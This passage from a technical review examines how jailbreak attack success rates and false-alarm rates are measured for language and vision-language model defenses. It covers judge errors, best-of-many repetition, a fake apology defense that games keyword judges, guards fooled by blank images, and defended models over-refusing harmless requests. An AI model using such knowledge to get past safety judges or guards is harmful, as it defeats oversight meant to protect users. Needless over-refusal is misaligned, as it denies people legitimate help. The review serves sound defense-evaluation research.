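The correction also needs a precise estimate of the FPR. If the 4% came from four wrong flags in 100 harmless answers, one more would have lowered the corrected rate from 1.2% to zero. With human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers and a test of 1,000 attacks, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 5%. Labeling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would only lower the upper limit to 3.4%.

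For a defense this strong, it is easier to have people read the 50 flagged answers and discard the wrong flags. They wouldn't see the harmful answers the judge missed, but there would be only about one here. A judge with a much lower TPR could miss many more, so the researcher should also check a sample of unflagged answers.

No correction helps when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about transaction-handling AI agents rather than jailbreaks, describes a batch in which an automated judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula could only give an estimate of zero or less for that batch. An ASR of 0% is similarly weak evidence unless the researchers have shown that their judge can recognize harmful answers from the defended model.

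### How often judges are wrong

The judge in the worked example is about as good as the best one in a recent comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled text answers. On the harder set, which had 330 answers and no refusals, the best judge was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It had an FPR of 3.9%, and the published scores imply a TPR of about 92%. A judge that gave a single overall verdict judged 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct.

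Judges can differ far more than that. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four judges score the same 596 text answers, about 45% of which were harmful according to a majority of human annotators. The published error rates imply these ASRs:

| Judge | Harmful answers it flagged | Flags that were correct | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
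| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task. The other three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions might do much better. Still, a researcher who used Qwen2.5-3B without checking it would conclude that these attacks almost never work.

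Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives only 8%, because it removes false positives but can't restore harmful answers the judge missed, a limitation Gao acknowledges.

Precision also changes with the true success rate, so a value measured on undefended models can be misleading when applied to a strong defense. The HarmBench classifier's FPR on Gao's data was about 16%. If the true success rate were 1%, the expected measured ASR would be about 17%, and multiplying it by the old precision would still give 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true 1% if the TPR and FPR stayed the same.

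A judge's error rates may change from one set of answers to another. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), the same classifier had a false positive rate of 26.8%, partly because it wrongly flagged many of the 100 benign examples in the test set. A judge's error rates therefore need to be measured on answers like the ones it will score.

A strict judge produces fewer false positives but misses more successful attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count an attack as successful only if the answer passes cutoffs on three scores. On 600 human-labeled answers, the FPR was 2.3%, but the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At those rates, an attack that always worked would have an expected measured ASR of only 76%, or 67% in biology. They deliberately balanced flagged and unflagged answers in the sample for two of the four models, so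 the rates in an ordinary test could differ. They also published error rates for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The highest FPR was 4.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from text-only models and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Accuracy varied by model and attack. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. But people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals. The study therefore shows that judges are bad at settling doubtful cases, and their accuracy would probably be much higher on a test that included those refusals.

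### An audit with images and audio

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) is one of the few sources of evidence on judging errors for multimodal models. The judge was GPT-4o with the HarmBench instructions, and people reviewed every answer it flagged. Between 1% and 43% of its flags were wrong, depending on the target model. The range was 1% to 22% for image inputs and 2% to 14% for audio. Some wrongly flagged answers described the picture or transcribed the recording without carrying out the request, which a text-only test would rarely include.

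Hughes and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, but the FPR in the formula is the share of harmless answers that a judge flags. The audit can't provide that rate because nobody reviewed the unflagged answers.

The two highest figures, 43% and 38%, came from text tests of systems with added defenses. Those systems' answers may have been harder for the judge to score, but a lower rate of successful attacks alone could produce a gap this large. With the example judge, the share of flags that are wrong rises from 3% to 46% as the true success rate falls from 60% to 5%, even though the judge's error rates stay the same.

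### One try or the best of many

An ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In a published comparison, two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat had ASRs of 89% and 31%. The researchers picked the most promising of 392 answers per request for the attack with the higher ASR, but generated only one answer per request for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that with a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts succeed at least once 98% of the time. The two ASRs estimate different probabilities, so they don't show which attack is better.

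Chouldechova and colleagues then measured what repetition achieves without any jailbreak. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, which makes answers more random. They counted a prompt as a success if the judge flagged any of its 50 answers. The ASR reached 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for one attempt on this model, and 88% for their best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should clearly have to beat plain repetition.

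The average success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the ASR is 20% whether each prompt gets one attempt or 50. If every prompt works a fifth of the time, the ASR rises from 20% with one attempt to almost 100% with 50. In Chouldechova and colleagues' tests on the 160 prompts, raising the temperature had little effect on the ASR for one attempt but left fewer prompts with no chance of success.

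False positives add up in the same way. A judge with an FPR of 4% and independent errors would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 87% of the time, so a perfectly safe model could have an ASR of 87%. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in this part of their argument. Their 83% is good evidence that repetition raises the score, but it may greatly overstate how often the model gave real help.

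*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the choice of judge can change the ASR considerably when there are thousands of attempts. The same text-only run had an ASR of 89% with one judge and 65% with another. In a human audit of a small model's answers, only 14% of those flagged by the more lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the other. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

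Repeated attempts also hide much of a filter's effect. Suppose a filter detects 90% of attacks, lowering the success rate per attempt from 20% to 2% for every request. With 50 independent attempts, the ASR falls only from almost 100% to 64%. This result helps predict what a persistent attacker could do, but a reader who calculated a detection rate from it would get 36% instead of 90%. Researchers should also report the ASR for one attempt and use the same number of attempts for every defense they compare.

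### Judging refusals of benign prompts

Measuring the false-alarm rate of a safety prompt or a retrained model also requires a judge, and the same formula applies, with refusals in place of harmful answers.

Suppose safety prompts A and B refuse 30% and 2% of benign inputs, and a judge recognizes 95% of refusals but mistakes 3% of ordinary answers for refusals. The measured false-alarm rate would be 30.6% for A and 4.8% for B. A refuses 15 times as many benign inputs as B but would appear to refuse only about six times as many. The judge's mistakes distort the false-alarm rate most when a defense has few false alarms, just as they distort the ASR most when a defense stops nearly every attack. Reviewing the apparent refusals by hand would remove most of the error for B.

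The simplest refusal judges search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Researchers who score attacks with them count any answer without such a phrase as a success. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with human labels on 100 text answers. Both judges missed 13.2% of harmful answers, but the keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless answers, while the GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged 4.8%.

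The 53.2% figure shows that the absence of a stock phrase is poor evidence of compliance. It is not the share of refusals that a keyword judge would miss on benign prompts, because some of those harmless answers may have been off-topic replies. If a keyword judge misses an unusually worded refusal of a benign prompt, the false-alarm rate will look too low. When the prompt includes an image, the judge might also count an answer as a refusal, such as "I can't read the small print, but the label lists peanuts." Keyword and model judges disagree on multimodal tests, so researchers need human labels for answers to benign prompts as well as to attacks.

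### Partial help and safe completions

The formulas assume that every answer is either harmful or harmless, but harm varies by degree. A model might explain only two steps of a five-step procedure, or it might give a safe completion, which offers general information without the dangerous details. Counting a safe completion as a refusal ignores its value to an honest user, while counting it as a successful attack makes a careful model look unsafe.

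This objection is serious because the choice of cutoff can reverse a ranking. Suppose two defenses each face 100 attacks:

| | No harmful help | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense X | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Defense Y | 70 | 28 | 2 |

If partial help counts as a success, the ASR is 10% for X and 30% for Y. If only full help counts, it is 10% for X and 2% for Y.

Researchers can deal with this by scoring answers on an ordered scale and reporting the ASR at more than one cutoff. Mu used a dataset with three labels (failed, partially successful and successful) and counted partial success as success in the main comparison. JADES gives a score from 0 to 1, with cutoffs at 0.25 and 0.75 separating the three labels, so a researcher could report an ASR at each cutoff. A defense with a lower ASR at both cutoffs allows less harm, regardless of how harmful partial answers are relative to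 full ones. The comparison between X and Y does depend on this, and Y is better if a partial answer does less than about 29% as much harm as a full one.

Each cutoff turns the scale back into a yes-or-no question, so the judge-error formula still applies. But the judge's TPR and FPR differ from cutoff to cutoff, so researchers have to check the judge separately at each one. For example, a judge may be good at recognizing full help but often confuse partial help with none. Lee and colleagues also discuss extending their correction directly to rating scales.

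A scale can score safe completions correctly if it measures harmful content and not just willingness to answer. Timm and colleagues listed the relevant information for each request and divided it into harmful and harmless topics. Their judge scores only the harmful topics, so general safety information doesn't count toward a successful attack. The threshold for success is at least half of the listed harmful content, because a response can be dangerous without including all of it.

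A scale with more levels still needs a definition of what it measures. Schwinn and colleagues used five levels and counted the top three, from partial compliance up, as harmful. Their annotators rated the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Timm and colleagues' annotators required specific, actionable guidance but did not check whether it was correct. A vague but eager answer could therefore count as a success under the first definition but not the second, even if both judges applied their definitions perfectly.

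## Experiments that test defenses on benign images and questions

In late 2024, several defenses for vision-language models blocked almost all attacks in tests, but few researchers had checked how they handled harmless requests. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) checked this in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* and found that defended models often refused even to describe a harmless picture, a problem they called over-prudence. The paradox in the title is that these models seemed both very easy to attack and very easy to defend.

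### Refusing to describe safe images

Guo and colleagues studied two defenses, VLGuard fine-tuning and the AdaShield safety prompt. They collected these FigStep results from the papers that introduced the defenses:

| Model | Defense | ASR without defense | ASR with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | 90.4% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard | 92.9% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | VLGuard | 93.6% | 0% |
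| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AdaShield-A | 70.5% | 10.5% |
| CogVLM | AdaShield-A | 85.2% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | AdaShield-A | 95.7% | 0% |

The ASR of undefended models varies with the test setup. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was 92.9% in one paper and 70.5% in the other, and Guo and colleagues measured 53.2% themselves. But a fall to zero is large from any of these starting points. The defenses also worked on attack datasets they were not built for, which could mean that they recognize harm in general or that they refuse almost everything.

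Guo and colleagues used two sets of benign inputs to help distinguish between these explanations. For the first, they asked the model to describe images from the safe category of the VLGuard dataset. For the second, they asked it questions from MM-SafetyBench that the benchmark's creators had rephrased to remove the harmful content, with either no image or a blank one. Both defenses caused high refusal rates on both sets.

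The image descriptions are better evidence than the rephrased questions, because a model has no good reason to refuse to describe a safe photograph. Some of the questions refer to a picture that the model never received, so declining to answer them can be reasonable. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and look mainly at how much each defense changed the refusal rate.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, later fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard data. The model then refused 100% of the harmful queries in their MM-SafetyBench test and 91% of the benign ones. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary instruction examples lowered the false-alarm rate to 57%, with detection still at 97%. Fine-tuning on SPA-VL, a dataset that discusses safety more than it teaches refusal, gave only 4% false alarms but 24% detection. These results confirm VLGuard's over-prudence and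 indicate that it comes from the training examples rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### An apology after every answer

Guo and colleagues also built a fake defense. They told three models to answer each question normally and then add "I'm sorry". The ASR on FigStep fell to nearly zero because the keyword judge counted the apology as a refusal. On MM-Vet, the set of ordinary image questions, the measured refusal rate rose from 0% to almost 100%, but the newest of the three models, InternVL2, answered the questions nearly as accurately as before.

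Both scores were wrong for the same reason. The fake defense had barely changed the answers, yet it would look perfect in a paper that reported only ASR and useless in one that also reported keyword-based false alarms. Of the three scores, only accuracy on MM-Vet showed how little the answers had changed.

To see whether a different judge would agree, Guo and colleagues compared the keyword judge with Llama Guard, using Cohen's kappa:

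κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the values were close to 0 or negative.

Two judges can agree on most answers and still have a kappa near zero. Suppose each judge flags five of 100 answers as harmful, but they flag different ones. They agree on 90 answers, and the agreement expected by chance is 90.5, so kappa is about −0.05. Both judges would give an ASR of 5% without agreeing on any successful attack. Matching ASRs from two judges are therefore weak evidence that either is right.

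### Detecting first, then responding

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative called LLM-Pipeline, which puts a text-only model, Llama 3.1, in front of the vision-language model. Llama 3.1 reads the typed question, sometimes with another model's caption of the image, and either rejects the request or passes it on.

The test of LLM-Pipeline used VLGuard, a good benign set because it pairs the same safe image with a harmful question and a harmless one, so a detector can't succeed by reacting to the image alone. GPT-4o compared the quality of answers to the harmless questions, so the test also penalizes a defense for making answers worse. LLM-Pipeline balanced safety and helpfulness better than a version of VLGuard fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned model had trained on this dataset.

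The pipeline's detection results are less convincing. The largest text-only detector missed only 2.8% of FigStep attacks when its instructions named the kind of harm to look for, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, text-only guards caught none of 100 harmful requests shown as pictures. Guo and colleagues classify FigStep's instructions as harmful text, so their detector may have received the request in typed form, which a real attacker would avoid. On MM-SafetyBench's pictures of text, the smaller Llama 3.1 model still missed 38.3% of attacks with captions, down from 77.7% without them.

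Captions seemed to have the opposite effect on another detector, Qwen2.5, whose measured ASR on safe images with harmful questions rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. Guo and colleagues read the answers and found that Qwen2.5 often still declined, but in words not on the keyword list. They present LLM-Pipeline less as a new defense than as a sign that these benchmarks are easy, since an existing text model already does well on them.

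### Refusing more, or telling inputs apart

Long and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms by which defenses produce extra refusals. A "safety shift" makes the model more likely to refuse every input, which corresponds to moving the threshold on an ROC curve. "Harmfulness discrimination" widens the gap between harmful and benign inputs, which corresponds to a better curve.

To measure each defense's effect, the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with or refuse each query, and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing. They calculated how far each defense moved the average probability for harmful queries and for benign ones, and whether the two distributions moved apart. Safety prompts and further training mostly raised both averages. Rewriting the query, for example by adding a caption or first analyzing the user's intention, tended to separate the distributions.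 Adding noise to the image or text did little, probably because the attacks in this test did not rely on fragile noise patterns.

A model's stated willingness to refuse can differ from its behavior, so Long and colleagues also measured actual refusals. The next table gives some of their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on harmful queries and on MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless queries that models tend to refuse. The last column gives the chance baseline, which is the share of harmful queries the undefended model would refuse if random extra refusals raised its false-alarm rate to the defense's.

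| Defense | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harmful refused by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3% | 14% |
| Prompt to be responsible | 32% | 4% | 15% |
| Prompt with demonstrations | 37% | 5% | 16% |
| Preference training on SPA-VL and ordinary data | 28% | 3% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on SPA-VL and ordinary data | 50% | 12% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard and ordinary data | 76% | 42% | 49% |
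| Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone | 90% | 79% | 81% |

VLGuard alone is close to a pure shift toward refusal, because refusing at random would have achieved most of its detection rate. The safety prompts clearly improved discrimination on this model, since they more than doubled the refusals of harmful queries while adding only one or two percentage points of false alarms. The distinction between the two mechanisms is useful, but it doesn't correspond neatly to types of defense, because fine-tuning can produce either a shift or better discrimination, depending on the data.

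Long and colleagues rank defenses by the average of the detection rate and the share of benign queries answered. This average equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so it makes the same unstated assumption as J about how bad a missed attack is relative to a refused benign query. By this measure, VLGuard used alone scored 0.55 on MOSSBench, the same as no defense.

They also combined defenses. On MM-SafetyBench, a prompt with demonstrations detected 15% of harmful queries and fine-tuning detected 20%. Together they detected 60%, with 10% false alarms. That detection rate is far above the 32% expected if their misses were independent. On MOSSBench, the same pair detected 65% of harmful queries, with 23% false alarms. Both rates are slightly worse than the roughly 69% and 16% expected under independence.

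Model size can matter as much as the choice of defense. When the image was replaced with a caption and a responsibility prompt was added, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 75% of the benign MM-SafetyBench queries, but the 13B version refused only 20%. Both models have weak built-in safety, refusing at most 10% of the harmful queries in that test without a defense. A prompt that helps such a model tell harmful queries from benign ones may add mostly false alarms to a newer model that already refuses the obviously harmful ones.

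### When a guard also sees the camera image

Giving a guard another input can change both its error rates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested this on agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. They used 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, disguised the unsafe ones with five jailbreak methods, and attached six guards, one at a time, to the same agent. Two of the guards could check either the text alone or the text together with the view from the agent's camera.

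The results below are for guards that check the agent's plan before it acts:

| Guard and planning model | Camera image | Attacks intercepted | Safe tasks intercepted | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 59.7% | 26.76% | 45.15% |
| EMBGuard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 30.6% | 18.12% | 50.67% |
| EMBGuard, GPT-4o | No | 62.0% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| EMBGuard, GPT-4o | Yes | 33.8% | 19.40% | 50.50% |
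| Llama Guard 3 Vision, GPT-4o | No | 55.6% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, GPT-4o | Yes | 33.9% | 11.71% | 57.86% |

With the image, both guards raised fewer false alarms and the agents finished more tasks, but the guards also let many more attacks through. A looser threshold would have the same effects, so these results alone don't show whether the image also made the guards worse at telling attacks from safe tasks.

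On the DeepSeek agent, EMBGuard with the image performed worse than the text-only guard would if it were switched off at random for 32% of inputs. Switching it off this way would lower the false-alarm rate to 18.1%, the same as with the image, but the guard would still intercept 40% of attacks instead of 31%. For Llama Guard, the same calculation gives an interception rate of 30%, below the 34% it achieved with the image, so a looser threshold could explain most of its change.

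Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary kitchens and living rooms in the camera view dilute the signs of an attack in the text. This is plausible but untested, and running the guards with a blank image would help check it. All five jailbreak methods changed only the typed instruction, so the image could provide reassuring context but contained no evidence of an attack. A guard that couldn't see the image would probably do far worse in a test that placed harmful text inside it.

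The completion rates also help check whether false alarms explain all the utility lost when a guard is added. Without a guard, the DeepSeek agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. If EMBGuard with the image blocked 18.12% of tasks regardless of difficulty and did not affect the rest, the agent would complete 50.66%, and it actually completed 50.67%. For the text-only version, the same calculation predicts 45.31%, and the agent completed 45.15%. For a guard that only passes or blocks, the false-alarm rate seems to account for nearly all of the lost utility.

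Whether the guard read the user's instruction or the plan mattered more than whether it saw the image. With GPT-4o as planner, text-only Llama Guard intercepted 60% of attacks and 2.7% of safe tasks when it read the instruction, compared with 56% of attacks and 21.7% of safe tasks when it read the plan. Wang and colleagues think individual actions in a plan may look risky out of context, which would explain why the guard intercepted more safe tasks.

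RoboSafe, the guard with the best safety scores, barely distinguished attacks from safe tasks. It intercepted 92.8% of attacks and 91.0% of safe tasks on the GPT-4o agent, and 77.5% of attacks and 74.9% of safe tasks on the DeepSeek agent. On the GPT-4o agent, it reduced the share of attacks that ended in physical harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, but intercepting 91% of all tasks at random would have reduced that share to about 4.3%.

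RoboGuard's false-alarm rate of 3.3% may depend on what counts as an interception. With DeepSeek, RoboGuard intercepted only 7% of attacks, but the rate of physical harm fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to RoboGuard's ability to make the agent replan. If replanning doesn't count as an interception, the false-alarm rate may also leave out safe tasks that RoboGuard changed.

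### Counting false alarms on ordinary questions

Newer defense papers often include some benign inputs. Nian and colleagues based their evaluation on a confusion matrix, the two-by-two table of attacks and benign inputs. Their detector, JailDAM, flags inputs that relate to a list of unsafe concepts differently than safe inputs do. A second system, JailDAM-D, adds a prompt telling the model to refuse whenever the detector flags an input. The paper reports F1, precision and recall for JailDAM-D, but no false-alarm rate.

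Readers can calculate one. If a test gives attacks and benign inputs equal weight, then

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1).

The published scores fit this assumption closely. For AdaShield-S on GPT-4o-mini, the formula gives 28.0% with each of the three attack datasets, which is 61 of the 218 MM-Vet questions. The other rates are:

| Model | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A | JailDAM-D |
|---|---|---|---|
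| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| CogVLM | 2.8% | 0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

JailDAM-D's rates match one or two questions out of 104, but no whole number out of 218. Nian and colleagues may have scored their own defense on fewer benign inputs than the others, perhaps because JailDAM needed some of the safe examples for training. With 104 questions, each false alarm changes the rate by about one percentage point.

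A defense with more false alarms can also have a higher F1. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with MM-SafetyBench attacks, F1 was 0.93 for AdaShield-S and 0.92 for AdaShield-A. AdaShield-S detected 99% of attacks, compared with 86% for AdaShield-A, but refused six times as many ordinary questions. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be 0.7% for AdaShield-S and 3.6% for AdaShield-A.

Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, do report false rejections directly. DefenSee describes different versions of an image in words, extracts any text it contains, and gives all of this to the model with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. To limit false alarms, it acts only on inputs that resemble known attacks or differ enough from known benign queries. These are the averages over MM-SafetyBench attacks and MM-Vet questions:

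| Defense | ASR, MiniGPT4 | ASR, LLaVA2 | False rejections, MiniGPT4 | False rejections, LLaVA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefenSee | 1.40% | 0.08% | 12.16% | 13.76% |
| AdaShield-A | 8.11% | 0.18% | 13.07% | 28.21% |
| AdaShield-S | 10.34% | 0.50% | 19.04% | 30.28% |
| ECSO | 43.04% | 35.10% | 3.90% | 3.21% |

An appendix in the paper swaps the two models' false-rejection rates, so it is unclear which rate belongs to which model. Whichever is correct, DefenSee had a lower ASR and fewer false rejections than both versions of AdaShield. ECSO had the fewest false rejections but let through most of the attacks that worked on the undefended models.

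There are three reasons to treat DefenSee's advantage cautiously. Wang, Fok and Thing chose its two thresholds using MM-Vet questions and MM-SafetyBench attacks, the same datasets they used for the final test. They picked the setting with the lowest sum of ASR and false rejection rate, which weights the two equally, as Youden's J does. On one of the two models, DefenSee falsely rejected 12.16% of questions and AdaShield-A 13.07%, a difference of two questions out of 218.

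The false-rejection rates are apparently averages of two judges, as the ASRs are, because a rate of 12.16% corresponds to 26.5 questions. One of the ASR judges looks for keywords, including "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note". If it also scored the benign answers, an answer explaining how to avoid a traffic jam could have counted as a refusal. Averaging also hides disagreement between the judges, since an ASR of 45% could mean that both found 45% or that one found 90% and the other none.

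These choices may help explain why the two papers disagree so much about AdaShield-A. Nian and colleagues' figures imply that it refused between 0% and 2.3% of MM-Vet questions, while Wang, Fok and Thing report 13% and 28%. The two papers also use different target models. A false-alarm rate evidently doesn't carry over from one paper to another, even when the benign questions are the same.

### Are the benign questions hard enough?

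MM-Vet tests skills such as reading text in images, arithmetic and general knowledge. Nian and colleagues' figures imply that none of their four undefended models refused any MM-Vet questions, and Guo and colleagues also found a refusal rate of 0% without a defense. MM-Vet can therefore expose a defense that breaks ordinary use, as AdaShield-S did on GPT-4o-mini. It is a weak test of whether a defense refuses harmless requests that look suspicious, and neither JailDAM nor DefenSee includes results for those.

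*MOSSBench* (2024) was designed to fill this gap. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it as 300 image-text pairs in three categories. "Exaggerated risk" covers pictures of things that seem more dangerous than they are, "negated harm" covers requests that mention harm in order to oppose or prevent it, and "counterintuitive interpretation" covers inputs that a model can easily misread as harmful. XSTest is an older, similar test suite for exaggerated safety behavior in text-only models.

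A defense that refuses few easy benign questions can still refuse many harder ones. When Long and colleagues added captions and a responsibility prompt to LLaVA-1.5-7B, it refused 4% of the benign MM-SafetyBench queries but 21% of those in MOSSBench. With a responsibility prompt and fine-tuning, it refused 7% and 28%. But with VLGuard fine-tuning alone, it refused more of the MM-SafetyBench queries (91%) than of the MOSSBench ones (79%). How hard a benign question is depends partly on what the defense has learned to react to, so results on one difficult set may not hold for others.

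MOSSBench is also small, with 300 questions. A defense that refuses 15 of them has a measured false-alarm rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. This sample is large enough to compare defenses like VLGuard and a short safety prompt, but not to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

Hard benign questions are most informative when tested alongside closely matched harmful ones. *MSSBench*, another benchmark described in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*, has 1,820 image-text pairs in which the picture determines whether answering is safe. Half the pairs are safe and half are unsafe, so a model that always refuses would score 50%. For instance, a question about how to practice a golf swing could be fine with a picture of an empty field and dangerous with a picture of a crowded room, so keywords in the question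 can't separate the two cases.

How to fix a defense that refuses harmless requests depends on why it refuses. *MOSSBench* divides a model's response into perceiving the input, reasoning about the user's intent and judging safety. A model that refuses because it mistakes a toy for a weapon needs better vision. If it recognizes the toy and still refuses, it needs a different threshold or better safety training.

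### Does safety always cost helpfulness?

In OR-Bench, a text-only benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This correlation is strong, which is a good reason to report both refusal rates, but it doesn't show how much over-refusal a given gain in safety must cause.

Rank correlation, the usual measure for such comparisons, ignores the size of the differences. Consider two imaginary groups of models:

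| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 60%, 75%, 90%, 99% | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% |
| Second group | 60%, 75%, 90%, 99% | 20%, 40%, 65%, 95% |

The rank correlation is 1 in both groups, but reaching almost complete safety raises the false alarm rate by three percentage points in the first group and by 75 in the second.

The models in such a comparison also differ in size, training data and developer. A developer worried about bad publicity might train a model to refuse more prompts of every kind, which would produce a correlation even if better training could avoid the trade-off. A judge that misclassifies one model's cautious answers as refusals can add to the correlation, because that model will appear to refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

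An experiment that changes one model and measures its refusals of both harmful and benign queries is better evidence about the trade-off. In Long and colleagues' tests on MOSSBench, preference training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals of harmful queries from 14% to 28% and left its refusals of benign ones at 3%. Asking the model to analyze the user's intention before answering raised refusals of harmful queries to 20% and lowered refusals of benign ones to 1%. These gains are modest and come from a weak model, but they show that a defense can improve safety without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

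## Experiments that move or blank the image

A guard can score well without recognizing harmful content if it has learned a feature that the attacks in a test share, such as the typed line that comes with FigStep's pictures. Researchers can check for this by changing only one part of an input, such as by replacing the harmful picture with a blank one or moving the harmful words to a place the guard doesn't read. If the guard's decision stays the same, the harmful content can't have caused it, so the guard hasn't detected that content even if its score is high.

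Subtracting a guard's flag rate on blank images from its flag rate on harmful ones shows how much of its detection rate depends on what the images show. If a guard flags 90% of harmful images and 88% of blank ones, the difference is only two percentage points.

### Harmless pictures with attack-style wording

Omni-UBench, by Wang and colleagues, includes large tests of this kind. It combines 183,977 text, image, audio and video inputs from 37 datasets into five modules. "Basic safety" contains plainly harmful requests, "jailbreak defense" contains 22 kinds of jailbreak, and "benign interference" contains ordinary questions. "Over-sensitivity" pairs harmless images, audio and video with text copied from jailbreaks. "Guardrail hallucination" replaces the content of test inputs with blanks. The main comparison covers seven general-purpose models acting as guards and eight dedicated guards.

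The over-sensitivity pictures come from MME, a general test of image understanding. Wang and colleagues replaced each picture's question with a line such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The benign-interference module uses MME with its original questions, so comparing the two false-alarm rates shows what the wording does:

| System | Flagged with the original question | Flagged with attack-style wording |
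|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 0% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, fine-tuned as a guard | 0% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all systems tested | 17% | 46% |

The average was 29% for recordings and 39% for videos. On a test with only ordinary questions, like the MM-Vet tests of JailDAM and DefenSee, MultiGuard would have had a false-alarm rate of 0% on images.

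A filter for jailbreak attempts can reasonably treat FigStep's exact wording as evidence, because few people type it and those who do may well be attempting a jailbreak. But some of the copied lines are things anyone might type, such as "Answer the question in the audio." The pairing was also random, so many of the requests make little sense. For these reasons, the 46% is better read as a sign of what the guards react to than as a forecast of false alarms in use.

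### Blank pictures and silent recordings

In the hallucination module, a white rectangle of the same size replaces each picture, and silence of the same length replaces each recording. A guard should let all of these inputs through. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 99% of the blank pictures and 100% of the silent recordings. Its safety score was still 80.3 out of 100, well above OmniGuard-7B's 67.1.

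The 7,281 blanked pictures match the combined size of two attack sets, MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench, which pairs unsafe images with harmless text. Weighting each guard's published detection rates by the size of the two sets gives its rate before blanking:

| System | Harmful pictures flagged | Blank versions flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 0% | 95 |
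| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0% | 87 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned | 85% | 49% | 36 |
| MultiGuard | 83% | 79% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 91% | 99% | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 59% | 68% | −9 |

MultiGuard's detection rate was almost twice OmniGuard-7B's, but nearly all of MultiGuard's detections would have happened without the picture, while all of OmniGuard-7B's depended on it. MultiGuard also had the highest jailbreak score of the 15 systems, 95.2. Both versions of Qwen2.5-Omni flagged blank pictures more often than harmful ones.

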